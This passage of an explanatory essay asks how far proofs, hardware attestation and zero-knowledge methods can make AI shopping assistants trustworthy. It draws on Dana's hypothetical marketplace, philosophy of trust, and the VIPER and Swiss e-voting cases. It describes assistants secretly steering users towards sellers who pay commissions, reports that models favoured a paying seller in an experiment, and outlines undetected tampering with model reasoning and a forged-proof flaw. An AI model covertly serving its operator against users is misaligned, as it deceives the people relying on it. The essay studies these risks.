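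4. The phone checks the signature and compares the fingerprints with those in the certificate. If they match, it encrypts Dana's request so that only the attested machine can read it.

Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which handles AI requests that are too demanding for the user's device, adds a public log. Apple records the fingerprint of each software release in the log, cannot secretly remove entries, and lets researchers inspect the software. A user's device sends requests only to servers that attest to running software listed in the log. If the system works as designed, Apple can't give one customer a special version without leaving a public record. The log helps only if somebody examines the entries. Apple built the system mainly to protect users' privacy, but a marketplace could use the same mechanism to show which assistant it runs.

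Dana would learn from the chip's report that the chip is genuine and had loaded the listed software before her request arrived. Changing the secret instruction would change the report if the prompt containing it is among the files the chip fingerprints. But if the software fetches the prompt from a database for each conversation, the marketplace can rewrite it without changing the report. The same is true of the catalogue and the sellers' product pages.

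Dana no longer has to take the marketplace's word for which software it loaded, but she has to trust the chip's manufacturer, the low-level software that controls the server, and the people who check the log. Apple itself designs its chips, its servers and the devices that check them. *AI's hidden attack surface* (Osborne, 2026) lists attacks on the memory of graphics processors, ways around server firmware protections, and counterfeit chips as weaknesses below the software layer. *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (Garland, 2026) describes a demonstration by the chipmaker Nvidia and Eclypsium, a company that sells protection against such attacks. It showed how an attacker who compromised the infrastructure could affect a model's reasoning without ordinary security tools detecting it. A proof about the model's weights would still be correct after such an attack.

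In 2024, Zhu, Yin and colleagues tested language models on Nvidia's H100 chips with the protected mode switched on. For most typical requests, it made the models less than 7 percent slower, mainly because moving data between the main processor and the graphics chip took longer.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of an answer

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The marketplace could use one to prove which model had answered Dana while keeping the model's weights secret. It would prove that weights matching a published commitment, which works like a fingerprint, produce that answer from Dana's conversation.

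Dana's phone can't run the whole model, so checking the proof has to take far less work than producing the answer. Random checks make this possible. Most of a language model's work is multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. Suppose *A* has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and *B* has the rows (2, 0) and (1, 2). Their product has the rows (4, 4) and (10, 8), but the marketplace claims it is a matrix *C* with the rows (4, 4) and (10, 9).

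A checker picks a random column of numbers *r* and compares *A*(*Br*) with *Cr* instead of repeating the multiplication. If *r* is (1, 1), the results are (8, 18) and (8, 19), which reveals the error. If *r* is (1, 0), both results are (4, 10) and the check misses it. When each entry of *r* is 0 or 1 with equal probability, a check misses a wrong product at most half the time, so the chance that 20 independent checks all miss it is at most about one in a million.

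Multiplying two matrices with 4,096 rows and columns each in the ordinary way takes about 69 billion multiplications of single numbers, while one check takes about 50 million. The checker sees the matrices in this simple version, but zero-knowledge systems can use related random checks on numbers that stay hidden behind the commitment. These systems generally work with whole numbers, so the marketplace would first have to convert the model's weights, and the safety proof would have to be about the converted model.

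Dana would learn that the committed model produced her answer. She would not have to trust the manufacturer of the marketplace's chips, but she would have to trust the mathematics behind the method, the program on her phone that checks the proof, and whoever established that the committed weights are the verified ones. The statement being proved must also specify the system prompt. If it requires only that *some* prompt led the model to this answer, the marketplace can use its secret instruction and still produce a valid proof.

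Producing the proofs is slow. In 2024, Sun, Li and Zhang reported that their system, zkLLM, could prove a complete run of a 13-billion-parameter model in just under 15 minutes, with a proof of less than 200 kilobytes. Provers may well have become faster since, but at that speed Dana would wait minutes for evidence about an answer that took seconds to generate.

The marketplace could save money by proving only a sample of its answers. It would first commit to all of them, and an auditor would then pick 300 at random and demand a proof for each. As with the 300 test requests earlier, this would very probably expose a different model that had produced 1 percent of the answers. The marketplace has to commit first because, if it knew the sample in advance, it could use the verified model only for those answers. Sampling is good at exposing widespread substitution, but a single swapped answer to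 Dana would probably go undetected.

### Certificates that other organisations can use

The developer of a model, the marketplace that deploys it and the regulator that approves it may be different organisations. Ammann argues in her 2026 plan for ARIA that the value of a proof depends on how many parties are willing to act on it. A regulator might want to accept a company's safety case, or one team might want to build on a component that another has verified. Neither took part in the original verification, so both need good reason to believe that the proof is about the system they are approving or using. They may also need to check this without seeing confidential information. Ammann thinks that zero-knowledge proofs, secure hardware and existing methods for protecting software supply chains could help, but that adapting them needs further work.

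Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that there is no straightforward way to know that a physical machine is the one described in a proof. Its circuits might differ from the design because of a manufacturing defect or a secret backdoor. Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* replies that cryptographic authentication can tie a certificate to a particular system and show that nobody has changed the system since. She suggests that hardware built to enforce rules on AI, such as the proposed flexHEG design, could support this. But she agrees that real confidence also requires hardware that nobody has tampered with.

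Her reply is convincing for software, where people can use a fingerprint to check that every bit matches. Dickson's objection still largely holds for hardware. Someone could prove that a chip's design is correct, but people would still have to inspect the factory or the finished chips to know that the chips match the design.

A model depends on more than its chips. Society Speaks' *Verified Machine Learning Infrastructure* (2026), a public discussion page, describes a study of whether formal methods could meaningfully secure the infrastructure AI runs on. *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers*, a report by the American research organisation RAND, proposes data centres with as few features as possible and formal methods for the most critical components. It concludes that proven technology is enough to build them. Because they would have fixed software, limited outside connections and restricted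 physical access, RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. Fixed software makes P4 much easier to establish. These data centres would suit a shopping assistant poorly, because it needs current prices from many sellers and its operator wants to update it often.

Governments face a similar problem when they check each other's compliance with AI agreements. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) makes deliberately pessimistic assumptions and still finds that many such agreements appear verifiable without speculative advances in technology. Existing hardware would be enough for some, but others would need major investment in new equipment. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) count identifying the models, data and code a party has used as part of verification, and caution that many of the necessary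 technologies have yet to be built or stress-tested. Governments can negotiate inspections of each other's data centres, which a customer cannot do.

### The right system can still be disloyal

Suppose the marketplace writes "favour partner sellers" into the system prompt, includes the prompt in the fingerprint, lists the fingerprint in a public log and supplies a zero-knowledge proof with every answer. Dana's phone checks everything and finds no fault, but the assistant still recommends the $450 record player because its seller pays a commission, although the same one is available for $425.

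Publishing the prompt would help, since a journalist or a rival could read the instruction and expose it. If the marketplace publishes only the prompt's fingerprint, Dana can tell that the prompt has not changed, but not what it contains. If training has built the preference for partner sellers into the weights, publishing the prompt won't reveal it.

The sellers have a related problem. Riedl and Desai explain that agency law also protects third parties, who need to know whom an agent is acting for before they decide whether to do business. Attestation could show a seller which program is making an offer, but the same program could be working for Dana or for the marketplace.

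Fingerprints, attestation and zero-knowledge proofs can help connect Dana's conversation to an existing proof that this exact assistant obeys a rule against hidden payments. If no one has proved that the assistant obeys the rule, these methods can establish which assistant passed over the $425 offer, but not whether it was acting in her interest.

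## What trust requires beyond correctness

Suppose all four premises hold for one narrow rule. The marketplace has proved that payments never affect how its shopping assistant ranks products, and Dana's phone has confirmed that she is talking to the assistant the proof covers. But last year a court fined the marketplace for secretly selling its customers' conversations. Dana has excellent evidence that payments don't affect the rankings, but she also has good reason to distrust the company. Whether she should trust the assistant depends partly on what trust is.

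### Reliance, trust and trustworthiness

In 1986 the philosopher Annette Baier distinguished trust from reliance. We rely on a stool to hold our weight, and if it breaks we may be hurt, but we don't feel betrayed, because a stool has no intentions. When we trust a person, we depend on her goodwill, so she can betray us. Trustworthiness is a quality of the person trusted, and people often trust those who don't deserve it. The philosopher Onora O'Neill has therefore argued for well-placed trust rather than more trust.

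*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi et al., 2020) adapts these ideas to AI. It defines a contract as any behaviour that a user expects from a system. A system is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it can keep the contract. A user trusts the system with that contract if she believes it can keep it and accepts that she could be harmed if it can't. Her trust is warranted if the system's trustworthiness causes it. To test this, researchers could measure people's trust, secretly make the system worse, and measure again. If the trust stays the same, something else was causing it, such as an attractive interface.

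By this definition, Dana's trust can be unwarranted even if the proof is sound. Suppose she trusts the assistant because its page carries a "formally verified" badge, and would trust it just as much if the marketplace had invented the badge. She is then merely lucky that the assistant will not fail her on rankings.

An auditor can make a customer's trust more reliable without teaching her any logic. If 100 shops display a badge claiming a valid proof and only 60 have one, a customer who believes every badge is right 60 percent of the time. If an auditor removes 36 of the 40 false badges, 60 of the remaining 64 are accurate, and she is right about 94 percent of the time. Her trust now depends on the proofs, although she has never read one. Jacovi and colleagues call this trust by proxy, and note that deciding which experts to believe is a matter of trust between people.

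They leave trust in the developer out of their model for the same reason. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) leave out even more in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*. They call a system safe if it never makes a false claim, and define trust as the assumption that the system is safe. People can then use trust as a premise in a proof. With a self-referring program much like Pérez-Acle's, they show that anyone who assumes the system is safe can solve a problem that the system itself never can. The definition works well for such theorems, but it leaves out motives, which are what Dana doubts.

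### A correct assistant from a distrusted company

Dana can have warranted trust in one contract, which is that payments don't affect rankings. But the marketplace could still sell her conversations, exclude cheap sellers from the catalogue or adopt a weaker rule next year.

Dana's distrust also affects how much a gap in the specification should worry her. Suppose there are ten ways to steer a shopper and the rule blocks nine. If a company's software steered people only by accident, and every way was equally likely, the rule would prevent nine accidents in ten. A company that wants to steer people will use the tenth way every time. It also wrote the rule, so it may have left that way open on purpose. Two companies could publish the same theorem with equally valid proofs, and Dana could reasonably expect worse treatment from the one she distrusts.

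In *AI and Trust* (2023), the security writer Bruce Schneier explains why people might distrust AI companies in general. He separates interpersonal trust, which is about someone's intentions, from social trust, which is about whether strangers and organisations behave predictably. Companies profit when customers confuse the two and treat a service as a friend. He describes online services as "double agents" that seem to work for their users but secretly also work for their owners. He argues that AI assistants will make this easier to hide because they talk like people. A user won't know whether a chatbot recommended a hotel because it suited her or because the hotel paid. The later experiment with sponsored flights showed that many models favour the seller who pays.

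A proof that the assistant follows its specification doesn't change what its owner wants. Schneier asks governments to regulate the companies that control AI, not the AI systems, and to give those companies fiduciary duties to their users. He wants companies to be predictable, but doesn't expect them to become kind. In his account, laws and security technologies make strangers predictable. A proof can serve as one of these technologies, because it gives Dana very strong grounds for predicting one kind of behaviour. Laws and penalties would have to deal with the rest.

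### Whether proofs of programs earn belief

Computer scientists were arguing about what a proof should make people believe long before anyone proposed proofs about AI. *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (De Millo, Lipton and Perlis, 1979) claimed that a proof alone does little to make mathematicians confident in a theorem. They become confident as colleagues read the proof, retell it, find other proofs and use the result. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. Mathematicians accepted it for eleven years, until Percy Heawood found a flaw.

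De Millo and colleagues thought that nothing similar could happen with proofs about programs, because these are too long and dull for anyone to read. They imagined a programmer who gives 300 lines of code to an automatic verifier and gets back 20,000 lines of proof and the message "VERIFIED". She would know that the program was formally correct, but not how safe or dependable it was, or what would happen outside its limits. Her confidence might even do harm, since people who believe that a system can't fail tend to remove its backups. In any case, De Millo and colleagues predicted that the message would never appear for a real program of any size.

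The seL4 kernel shows that the prediction was wrong. In *Social processes, program verification and all that*, Asperti, Geuvers and Natarajan (2009) explain why the unreadability of proofs mattered less than expected. A traditional proof both certifies that a statement is true and explains why. A machine can take over the certifying and leave the explaining to people. They cite an early reply by W. D. Maurer, who pointed out that nobody reads the machine code a compiler produces either. They also quote the computer scientist Leslie Lamport, who did not think a general election should decide whether a theorem is correct.

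Richard Lipton looked back on the dispute with mixed feelings in *A Polemical Overreach?* (2019). A reader's comment on his essay describes a good test of what verification achieves. Researchers tested many C compilers on randomly generated programs and found bugs in all of them, but after about six years of processor time they had found no wrong-code errors in the verified part of one compiler, CompCert.

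Lipton still asks who proves that the specification is correct, a question that machine checking has not answered. People's wishes are informal and a specification is formal, so the step from one to the other has to be informal. Asperti and colleagues accept this and, following Maurer, treat the informal step as one of two necessary halves of the argument for a program's correctness.

De Millo and colleagues also argued that checking a program against its specification is useful only if people derived the two independently, and that in practice developers keep adjusting each to fit the other. Language models have since made the same mistake, writing specifications that described a program's faults.

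Trust also still depends on the social process that mathematicians rely on. People need to read the specifications and assumptions, though no community will read 180 million lines of machine-written proof, and none needs to. If nobody reads the specifications and assumptions, the old objection to unread proofs applies to them in full.

The philosopher James Fetzer's *Program Verification* (1988) started a second dispute. Fetzer thought that De Millo and colleagues had reached the right conclusion for the wrong reason. He argued that mathematicians can prove things about an algorithm because it is abstract, but a running program is a physical process, and people can learn how it behaves only from experience. Even in theory, therefore, no one could completely guarantee a program's performance. *Editorial Process Verification*, an angry letter to the journal, replied that verification had never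 aimed at an absolute guarantee.

Barwise (1989), in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, offered a way to reconcile the two sides. A proof is about a mathematical model of a computer, and usually only experience can show that the model fits the machine. This is true of all applied mathematics, which still gives people justified beliefs about the world. Models of computers are also better than most, because people built the machines and understand them well. Barwise warned against forgetting that the model and the machine are different. By 1990 the two sides were closer. Fetzer (1990) wrote that the issue was how confident people needed to be, and that they could not know whether a system would perform as intended without testing it.

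A proof checker can't settle this part of the dispute, because it examines only the proof about the model. Attestation of the loaded software and proofs that describe the processor narrow the gap between the model and the running system, but don't close it.

### Experts, auditors and penalties

Dana at least knows that she is using an assistant. In *The Sanction of Authority*, Knowles and Richards (2021) consider people who encounter AI without choosing it or even noticing it, for instance when software helps a bank decide on a loan. These people can't assess each system or punish a bad one by taking their business elsewhere. Knowles and Richards argue that such people trust or distrust AI as an institution, meaning the rules for AI and the bodies that enforce them. Similarly, a patient trusts a stranger in a white coat because she believes that the medical profession has standards and punishes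 doctors who break them.

On this account, the public needs expert auditors who can examine a system and have the power to penalise its maker. The auditors need documents written for them and agreed ways to connect technical facts with legal ideas such as fairness. They also need a growing record of earlier decisions, like case law, so that they treat similar systems alike. When they find a harmful system, they should withdraw it publicly, because people trust rules more when they can see someone enforcing them.

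A certificate would suit such an auditor well. Advertising it to the public might not help, since Knowles and Richards list stressing purely technical reasons for trust among the behaviours that damage it. They also think that explaining a system's inner workings to the public can backfire, because it suggests that ordinary people are expected to check the system themselves. They derive these claims from sociological theory and did not test them. Their other warning, that a component can work perfectly inside a system that treats people badly, is easier to confirm. For example, a verified ranking program can be used with a catalogue that leaves out the cheapest sellers.

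People can reasonably trust something without understanding a proof about it, and aircraft are the best example. Passengers can't inspect an aircraft or follow the calculations behind it. Schneier trusts the airline to provide a trained and rested pilot, without knowing anything about the pilot. This trust is warranted to the extent that regulators ground unsafe aircraft, because passengers would then stop flying in them. Dana relies on experts for nearly everything, so having to rely on them for a proof doesn't count against proof in particular.

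But aviation has advantages that shopping assistants lack. A crash is public, investigators find out what caused it, and the crew share the passengers' danger. If an assistant steers Dana to the more expensive record player, she may never notice, just as most shoppers in the e-book experiment didn't. Regulators who wait for complaints will miss most of this harm. Proof is therefore more attractive for assistants than the comparison with aircraft suggests, because a proof that payments don't affect rankings doesn't depend on shoppers noticing bias.

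### What a proof offers people who distrust its maker

Dana wants a certificate from the marketplace because she distrusts it; she would hardly ask a friend for one. A proof is unusually good evidence in that situation because nobody has to trust its author. A rival marketplace can run the certificate through its own checker and has a motive to announce any error. If it finds none, Dana has better evidence than the maker's word. Regulators and hostile journalists can repeat the check, but they have no similar way to test a company's statement that it trained its model to put users first.

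*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* extends this argument to companies and governments that distrust one another. They might agree that a DNA synthesiser must not make any sequence flagged as dangerous, or that a training run must stay below a certain amount of computation. Each party could then check a proof for itself. Ammann argues that trust in test results is harder to justify unless the parties share much more information, some of it commercially or strategically sensitive.

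A rival's check works when the parties have already agreed on the property. It helps Dana less in judging whether the marketplace chose the right one. A rival that also takes commissions has reason to expose an invalid proof but no reason to demand a stricter rule. She needs critics with different interests, such as a consumer group, to challenge the choice of property.

A formal specification gives critics something definite to criticise. Ammann contrasts such a specification, which different people can audit, with Constitutional AI, a method in which developers train a model on written principles. Anyone can read the principles, but it is unclear how they affect what the model does. If a specification allows payments to decide between two equally good offers, a consumer group can find that permission in the text and object to it. In a trained model, the same preference could be spread across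 billions of weights. Auditing works only if the company publishes the whole specification, including its definitions. A rule against "payments" means little if the definition excludes discounts that sellers give the marketplace.

### Who chooses the specification

Lamport's remark about elections applies to whether a theorem is true, but people might reasonably vote on what the theorem should be about. Suppose the marketplace could prove that its assistant follows any one of three rules, and that the numbers measure each rule's value to two groups.

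| Rule | Shoppers | Small sellers |
|---|---|---|
| Payments never affect the ranking | 8 | 1 |
| Payments may decide between equally good offers | 5 | 4 |
| Payments may affect any ranking, with a label | 2 | 6 |

Shoppers prefer the first rule, while small sellers prefer the last because new shops struggle to get noticed without advertising. Even if all three proofs were flawless, they would not be a reason to favor one group's interests over the other's. If the marketplace chooses alone, it will probably also consider its own interests.

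Ammann claims that guaranteed safe AI is open to democratic input, because a safety specification can express limits on risk that a society has chosen through collective deliberation. Companies that rely on secret system prompts give the public nothing comparable to discuss. In her 2026 plan for ARIA, she proposes research on processes in which diverse groups deliberate about acceptable risks and specifications. She also wants mathematical methods for combining their preferences, including bargaining solutions that work when those preferences are only partly known.

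The best-known bargaining solution comes from the mathematician John Nash. It multiplies the groups' gains over what each would have without an agreement, and selects the option with the largest product. If both groups would have nothing without an agreement, the products are 8, 20 and 12, so the compromise in the middle row wins. The method avoids the earlier impossibility result about rankings because it uses the strength of people's preferences as well as their order.

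The outcome depends heavily on what happens without an agreement. Suppose small sellers could move to another website, which would be worth 3 to them. The first rule is now worse for them than leaving. The second gives gains of 5 and 1, for a product of 5, and the third, labelled advertisements, gives gains of 2 and 3, for a product of 6. The third rule now wins because small sellers have a better alternative, even though nobody's opinion of the rules has changed. A proof checker could confirm this arithmetic, but people would still have to decide whether a group with better alternatives deserves a better rule, and who gets to speak for shoppers.

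Ammann treats these as questions about legitimacy as well as mathematics. She asks which institutions could keep the process accountable and let people contest its results, and she aims for specifications "defensibly close to what affected publics would endorse on reflection". By May 2026, ARIA had committed all the money for the part of the programme that includes this work. Ammann's plan describes what the research should achieve but reports no results. For now, the marketplace can write its rule without consulting anyone, and doing so does not make the proof less valid.

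## How people have responded to mathematical assurance

People had to decide how far to rely on technical assurances they could not easily check long before anyone proposed proofs about AI. In Britain, a company sued the government over a computer chip that both had presented as proved correct. Germany's constitutional court rejected voting machines that officials had approved, because ordinary voters could not check them. In Switzerland, researchers forged the kind of proof that was supposed to expose any tampering with an online vote.

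### A chip sold as proved

In the 1980s, Britain's Ministry of Defence feared that computer faults would cost lives. Three researchers at its laboratory in Malvern designed VIPER, a simple processor for systems such as aircraft controls and nuclear reactor shutdown. The sociologist MacKenzie gives the most detailed account in *Knowing Machines*. The laboratory's director called VIPER "the first commercially available microprocessor with a proven correct design", according to a newspaper article reprinted in RISKS Digest (1991), an online forum about computer failures.

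The designers described the chip at four levels. The top level specified what each instruction should do. Below it were the steps for carrying out an instruction, then the chip's main components, and finally its logic gates, the small circuits that make up a chip. A proof of the design had to connect the top level to the gates. NASA commissioned an American firm to review the evidence. In the resulting *Report on the Formal Specification and Partial Verification of the VIPER Microprocessor*, Brock and Hunt (1991) accepted a machine-checked proof linking the top two levels but found no complete proof that reached the gates.

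| Connection | What people had done | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Top level to steps | Avra Cohn, at Cambridge, completed a machine-checked proof of over a million inferences | Nothing in the proof itself, but no other proof connected with it |
| Top level to components | Cohn worked through more than 7 million inferences | The final comparison of results |
| Components to gates | The designers simulated more than 6,000 test patterns | A proof that the patterns covered every case |

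The arithmetic unit shows why the last connection was difficult. There are far too many pairs of 32-bit numbers to simulate, so the designers divided the unit into eight 4-bit slices. A slice that adds two 4-bit numbers and a carry has only 512 cases. But correct slices do not guarantee a correct unit, because the circuits that pass carries between them could be wrong. The designers had only ordinary engineering arguments that the complete unit was correct.

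Even a complete proof would have covered less than a buyer might expect. VIPER was supposed to stop if the memory took too long to respond, but the top-level specification did not include this requirement. VIPER was also supposed to stop when a sum overflowed, as when adding 1 to 2,147,483,647 gives −2,147,483,648 in the usual 32-bit notation. Nobody could prove that it did so correctly, because the specification did not cover negative numbers and described addition only as an operation on strings of bits.

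Cohn had warned about the advertising in May 1988. She wrote that people who took such claims as a promise that the design could not fail might cause a catastrophe. Charter Technologies, a small firm that sold software for VIPER under licence, said it did not see her report until mid-1989. That autumn its managing director met John Cullyer, who had led the design team. Cullyer had already read a draft of Brock and Hunt's review and repeatedly written "agreed" in the margin.

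Customers and suppliers then began to ask what they had been promised. *VIPER info from COMP.RISKS* (Windley, 1990) reproduces a report that an Australian company was threatening legal action after spending 18 months using VIPER to develop a control system for railway crossings. Marconi, which made prototype chips, was holding back until the ministry said what it could guarantee.

In January 1991, Charter sued the ministry for negligent misrepresentation, alleging that nobody had proved the design and that Charter had wasted money and staff time as a result. The ministry denied this and required Charter to put up £75,000 towards its legal costs. Charter stopped trading in May and dropped the case, so no court decided what "proved" meant.

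The ministry argued in Parliament that theoreticians disagreed about the word. A junior minister said that the team had used the best methods available and that nobody had found an error in the design (Hansard, 1991). Brock and Hunt did not claim to have found an error in the chip. They accepted that engineers had tested VIPER thoroughly by ordinary standards, but concluded that it "has not been formally verified".

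MacKenzie (1996), in *Proof and the computer*, identifies two ideas of proof behind such disputes. In logic, a formal proof spells out every step according to fixed rules. Mathematicians usually publish looser but still rigorous arguments that convince other experts. By the logicians' standard, only Cohn's first result counted as a proof. VIPER's defenders could reply that most of mathematics would fail that standard too. The project leader, John Kershaw, conceded in a foreword to Brock and Hunt's report that, strictly speaking, nobody can prove anything about a physical device. Fetzer had made the same point about programs.

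The dispute's effect on people's trust in the chip is harder to determine. A minister expected critical defence equipment to contain VIPER from the early 1990s (Hansard, 1988), but by May 1991 no safety-critical system under the ministry's control used it. MacKenzie gives several other reasons for the poor sales. VIPER was too slow and simple for many purposes, and government policy did not allow the ministry to insist on it. Buyers also preferred processors they knew, even ones with known bugs, apparently because they valued years of experience with an imperfect chip more than a proof about a new one.

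Charter and the Australian company had paid partly for a reason to trust VIPER, and that reason was weaker than advertised. They complained about this rather than about any chip failure. A marketplace that called its shopping assistant "proved loyal" because of a theorem about rankings would invite the same complaint, even from customers the assistant had served well.

A modern proof checker would have rejected a proof with so many missing steps. Buyers today would more likely dispute the specification, or advertising that claimed more than was proved. In *Negotiating Arithmetic, Constructing Proof*, MacKenzie recalls predicting in 1987 that there would be a court case about the nature of proof, and predicts another about the internal structure of formal proofs. Small checkers that both sides can run make the second case less likely, though lawyers could still argue about the axioms.

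In April 1991, even though Charter's case was still open, the ministry issued a standard that favoured fully formal proof for its most critical software.

### A check that every voter can make

VIPER's buyers were engineers who could hire other engineers to read the evidence, but voters are in a different position. The Library of Congress' *Germany* (2009) reports that 39 voting districts used electronic voting machines in Germany's 2005 parliamentary election. The assurance offered to voters was official approval of the machines, not a mathematical proof. The Federal Returning Officer's *Voting machines* explains that the interior ministry had to authorise both the machines' construction and their use.

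The Federal Constitutional Court ruled on two complaints about the election, holding that citizens must be able to check the essential steps of voting and counting "reliably and without special expert knowledge". Its *Judgment of the Second Senate of 3 March 2009* (2009) derives this requirement from the principle that elections are public, and allows exceptions only where other constitutional interests justify them. The court let the election result stand because there was no sign that the machines had miscounted. As with VIPER, the objection concerned the grounds for confidence rather than a known fault.

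The Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, had campaigned against the machines on this point and welcomed the decision. Its *Federal Constitutional Court Stops Electronic Voting Roulette* (2009) adds that the court did not consider fast results a requirement of democratic elections, so convenience was a poor argument for giving up the public check.

A formally verified voting machine would not automatically pass the court's test. To rely on a proof, a voter would have to understand the specification, trust the proof checker and know which software was running. A voter who isn't an expert would depend on experts for all of this. But if the machine prints each vote on a slip of paper, which the voter reads before it drops into a box, she can later watch officials count the slips. If the machine reported 420 votes for one candidate and 380 for another, and the slips match, she has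 good evidence about the result without knowing anything about the software.

Users can check some of what a shopping assistant does in a similar way. If it showed Dana every offer for the same record player, with prices, she could see without a proof that it had recommended the $450 offer over the $425 one. But the list would not reveal a seller the marketplace had left out, or show whether the assistant had exaggerated the sound quality of a sponsored model. A layperson may have no way to check that kind of advice, and Dana has to either rely on experts or go without assurance.

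The ruling is better evidence about what a public institution may owe its citizens than about what would persuade a shopper. It interprets the German constitution and does not measure how far voters trusted the machines. Nor does it cover commercial products. Elections also have a special need for public checks, since the losing side has to accept the result.

### Forged proofs of an honest election

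Switzerland tried to give voters and auditors mathematical evidence. Swiss Post, the national postal service, offered the cantons an online voting system made by Scytl. Four cantons had used an early version since 2016. In 2018 Swiss Post proposed a new version, sVote 2.1, for use by whole electorates, and promised "complete verifiability".

The promise had two parts. Each voter received a sheet by post with a secret code for every possible answer. When she voted online, the system sent back the code for the answer it had recorded, so she could notice if her computer had changed her "yes" to a "no". After voting closed, several servers would shuffle the encrypted votes to hide who had cast which, then decrypt them. They would also produce zero-knowledge proofs that they had not altered any votes, and auditors would check these proofs.

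Swiss rules required Swiss Post to publish the source code of its electronic voting system, which it did in early 2019. It also invited hackers to attack the system from 25 February to 24 March. In *How not to prove your election outcome*, Haines, Lewis and colleagues examined a copy of the code circulating online and found several ways to produce false proofs that passed the system's checks.

One flaw involved the way a voter's computer answers a random challenge. The real system uses powers of very large numbers, which keep the computer's key secret, but ordinary multiplication shows the idea. Suppose the key is 2, and the computer has to prove that *F* is twice *E*. It chooses two numbers, *a* and *B*, then receives a random challenge *c* and replies with a number *z*. The checker accepts if

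*z* = *a* + 2*c* and *z* × *E* = *B* + *c* × *F*.

An honest computer sets *B* to *a* × *E* and replies with *a* + 2*c*, so both equations hold whatever the challenge is. If a dishonest computer claims that 10 is twice 6 and sets *a* to 1 and *B* to 12, the equations hold only if the challenge is 3. When the challenge comes from a huge range of numbers, the dishonest computer will almost certainly fail.

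In an online vote, the computer calculates the challenge itself, as a cryptographic fingerprint of the numbers in the proof. This is safe if the fingerprint covers all of them, because changing any number then changes the challenge. But sVote's fingerprint left out *E*, so a computer programmed to cheat could fix *F* = 10, *a* = 1 and *B* = 12, calculate the challenge and only then choose *E*. If the challenge is 3, *z* is 7, and solving 7 × *E* = 12 + 30 gives *E* = 6. The proof passes the check, although 10 is not twice 6. For a different challenge, the computer would choose a different *E*.

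In the real system, *E* was the encrypted vote. Malicious software on a voter's computer could use the flaw to send a meaningless vote and still get the right code back. The voter would think everything had worked, but the system would later discard her vote as invalid.

Mathematicians had proved the underlying method secure, but only when the prover receives the statement in advance. Other flaws also resemble ways the premises of a proof about AI could fail.

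| Flaw in sVote | Similar premise |
|---|---|
| The facts that a voter's computer proved did not add up to a valid vote | P1, the specification says what people want |
| Nobody could rule out a hidden trapdoor in some of the system's public numbers | P2, the assumptions hold |
| The security report analysed one decryption proof, but the system used another | P4, the system in use is the one that was proved |

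The trapdoor would have let a dishonest server replace votes while shuffling them and still pass the check. Scytl said its code already contained a safe way to generate the numbers. Haines and colleagues replied that the system did not use it and that, as far as they knew, none of the official audits had noticed. They looked at only a small part of the code and thought more flaws might remain. They still want developers to supply formal proofs, because these make assumptions explicit, but they regard proofs as "part of the scrutiny process not a substitute for open scrutiny".

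### What followed in Switzerland

The authorities acted quickly. On 12 March 2019, the Swiss Federal Chancellery called the shuffling flaw significant but said it did not affect the version already in use (*Release of source code leads to discovery of flaw*). Swissinfo reported that the new system did not meet the legal requirements and that Swiss Post admitted the error had been identified in 2017 (*Hackers uncover ‘significant’ flaw in Swiss Post e-voting*). Researchers then found another flaw, in the check with the printed codes, that did affect the older version, and Swiss Post withdrew that version from the 19 May vote. The Chancellery had no indication that anyone had manipulated earlier votes (*Federal Chancellery to review e-voting*).

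The Organisation of the Swiss Abroad was "deeply disappointed" by the withdrawal, Swissinfo reports, and described the loss of online voting as a denial of its members' democratic rights. A citizen overseas whose postal ballot may arrive late might prefer a flawed online system to none. People may keep using a system because they lack a good alternative, so their use of it is a poor measure of whether they trust it.

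The publication rule also helped people outside Switzerland. Haines and colleagues found that one of the weaknesses was present in a system that the Australian state of New South Wales was using in an election at the time. The public could not examine that code, so voters there might have felt more confident than the Swiss, but only because they knew less. In Switzerland, official permission to use the system changed when researchers found a fault, as one would expect if confidence depends on quality.

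After the withdrawal, the Swiss Federal Chancellery commissioned independent experts, whose reports it lists in *Review Swiss Post system with individual verifiability 2019*. According to the Chancellery, the federal government licensed three cantons for new trials in August 2023. Graubünden followed that November. Swiss Post now pays hackers to attack the system every year. In 2026 they found six vulnerabilities and earned 38,000 francs, according to Netzwoche's *Ethische Hacker finden 6 Bugs im E-Voting-System der Post* (2026). None was critical, but Swissinfo's *Swiss Post reports e-voting system has no major vulnerabilities* (2026) mentions one high-risk issue.

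In the worst failure of 2026, the canton of Basel-Stadt could not decrypt 2,048 electronic votes on 8 March because every key to the electronic ballot box failed (Swissinfo, *E-voting debacle in Basel*, 2026). Prosecutors opened a criminal investigation after finding grounds for an initial suspicion of electoral fraud, and the canton suspended its e-voting trial until the end of the year. Proofs of correct counting could not help these voters, because there was no count to check. They needed assurance that the system would count their votes at all, just as users need an AI assistant to do its job as well as avoid harm.

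One of the affected voters, a Swiss citizen living in Alsace, complained that the canton had violated her political rights. The cantonal government agreed within days, but she appealed because she also wanted a ruling on whether officials had been careless. The Federal Supreme Court declared her appeal inadmissible because the government had already granted her original request, so she obtained no finding about who was responsible.

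Other cantons carried on with online voting. Inside IT's *Kantone weiten Tests von E-Voting aus* (2026) reports that five offered it on 29 November 2026 and that all five plan to expand it. Neuchâtel offered it for the first time since 2019. About one in six voters there (19,115 people) had registered for online voting, and 51 percent of them voted online. Turnout in the whole canton was 42 percent. The difference doesn't show that online voting raised turnout or trust, since people who register are probably keener to vote anyway. In Graubünden, about two thirds of voters will have access from February 2027. Geneva, which once ran its own system, wants to start using Swiss Post's in June 2027, according to Netzwoche's *Genf steht vor E-Voting-Comeback* (2026).

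Officials have evidently regained confidence. Ordinary voters may have too, but most of these figures describe what the cantons offer. An election system is also easier to verify than an assistant's objective, because all sides agree that it should count every valid vote once, as the voter cast it. Researchers who showed that a false count could pass as correct had therefore clearly found a fault. Someone who objected to a proof that an assistant is loyal might first have to argue about what loyalty requires.

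### What users make of guarantees and labels

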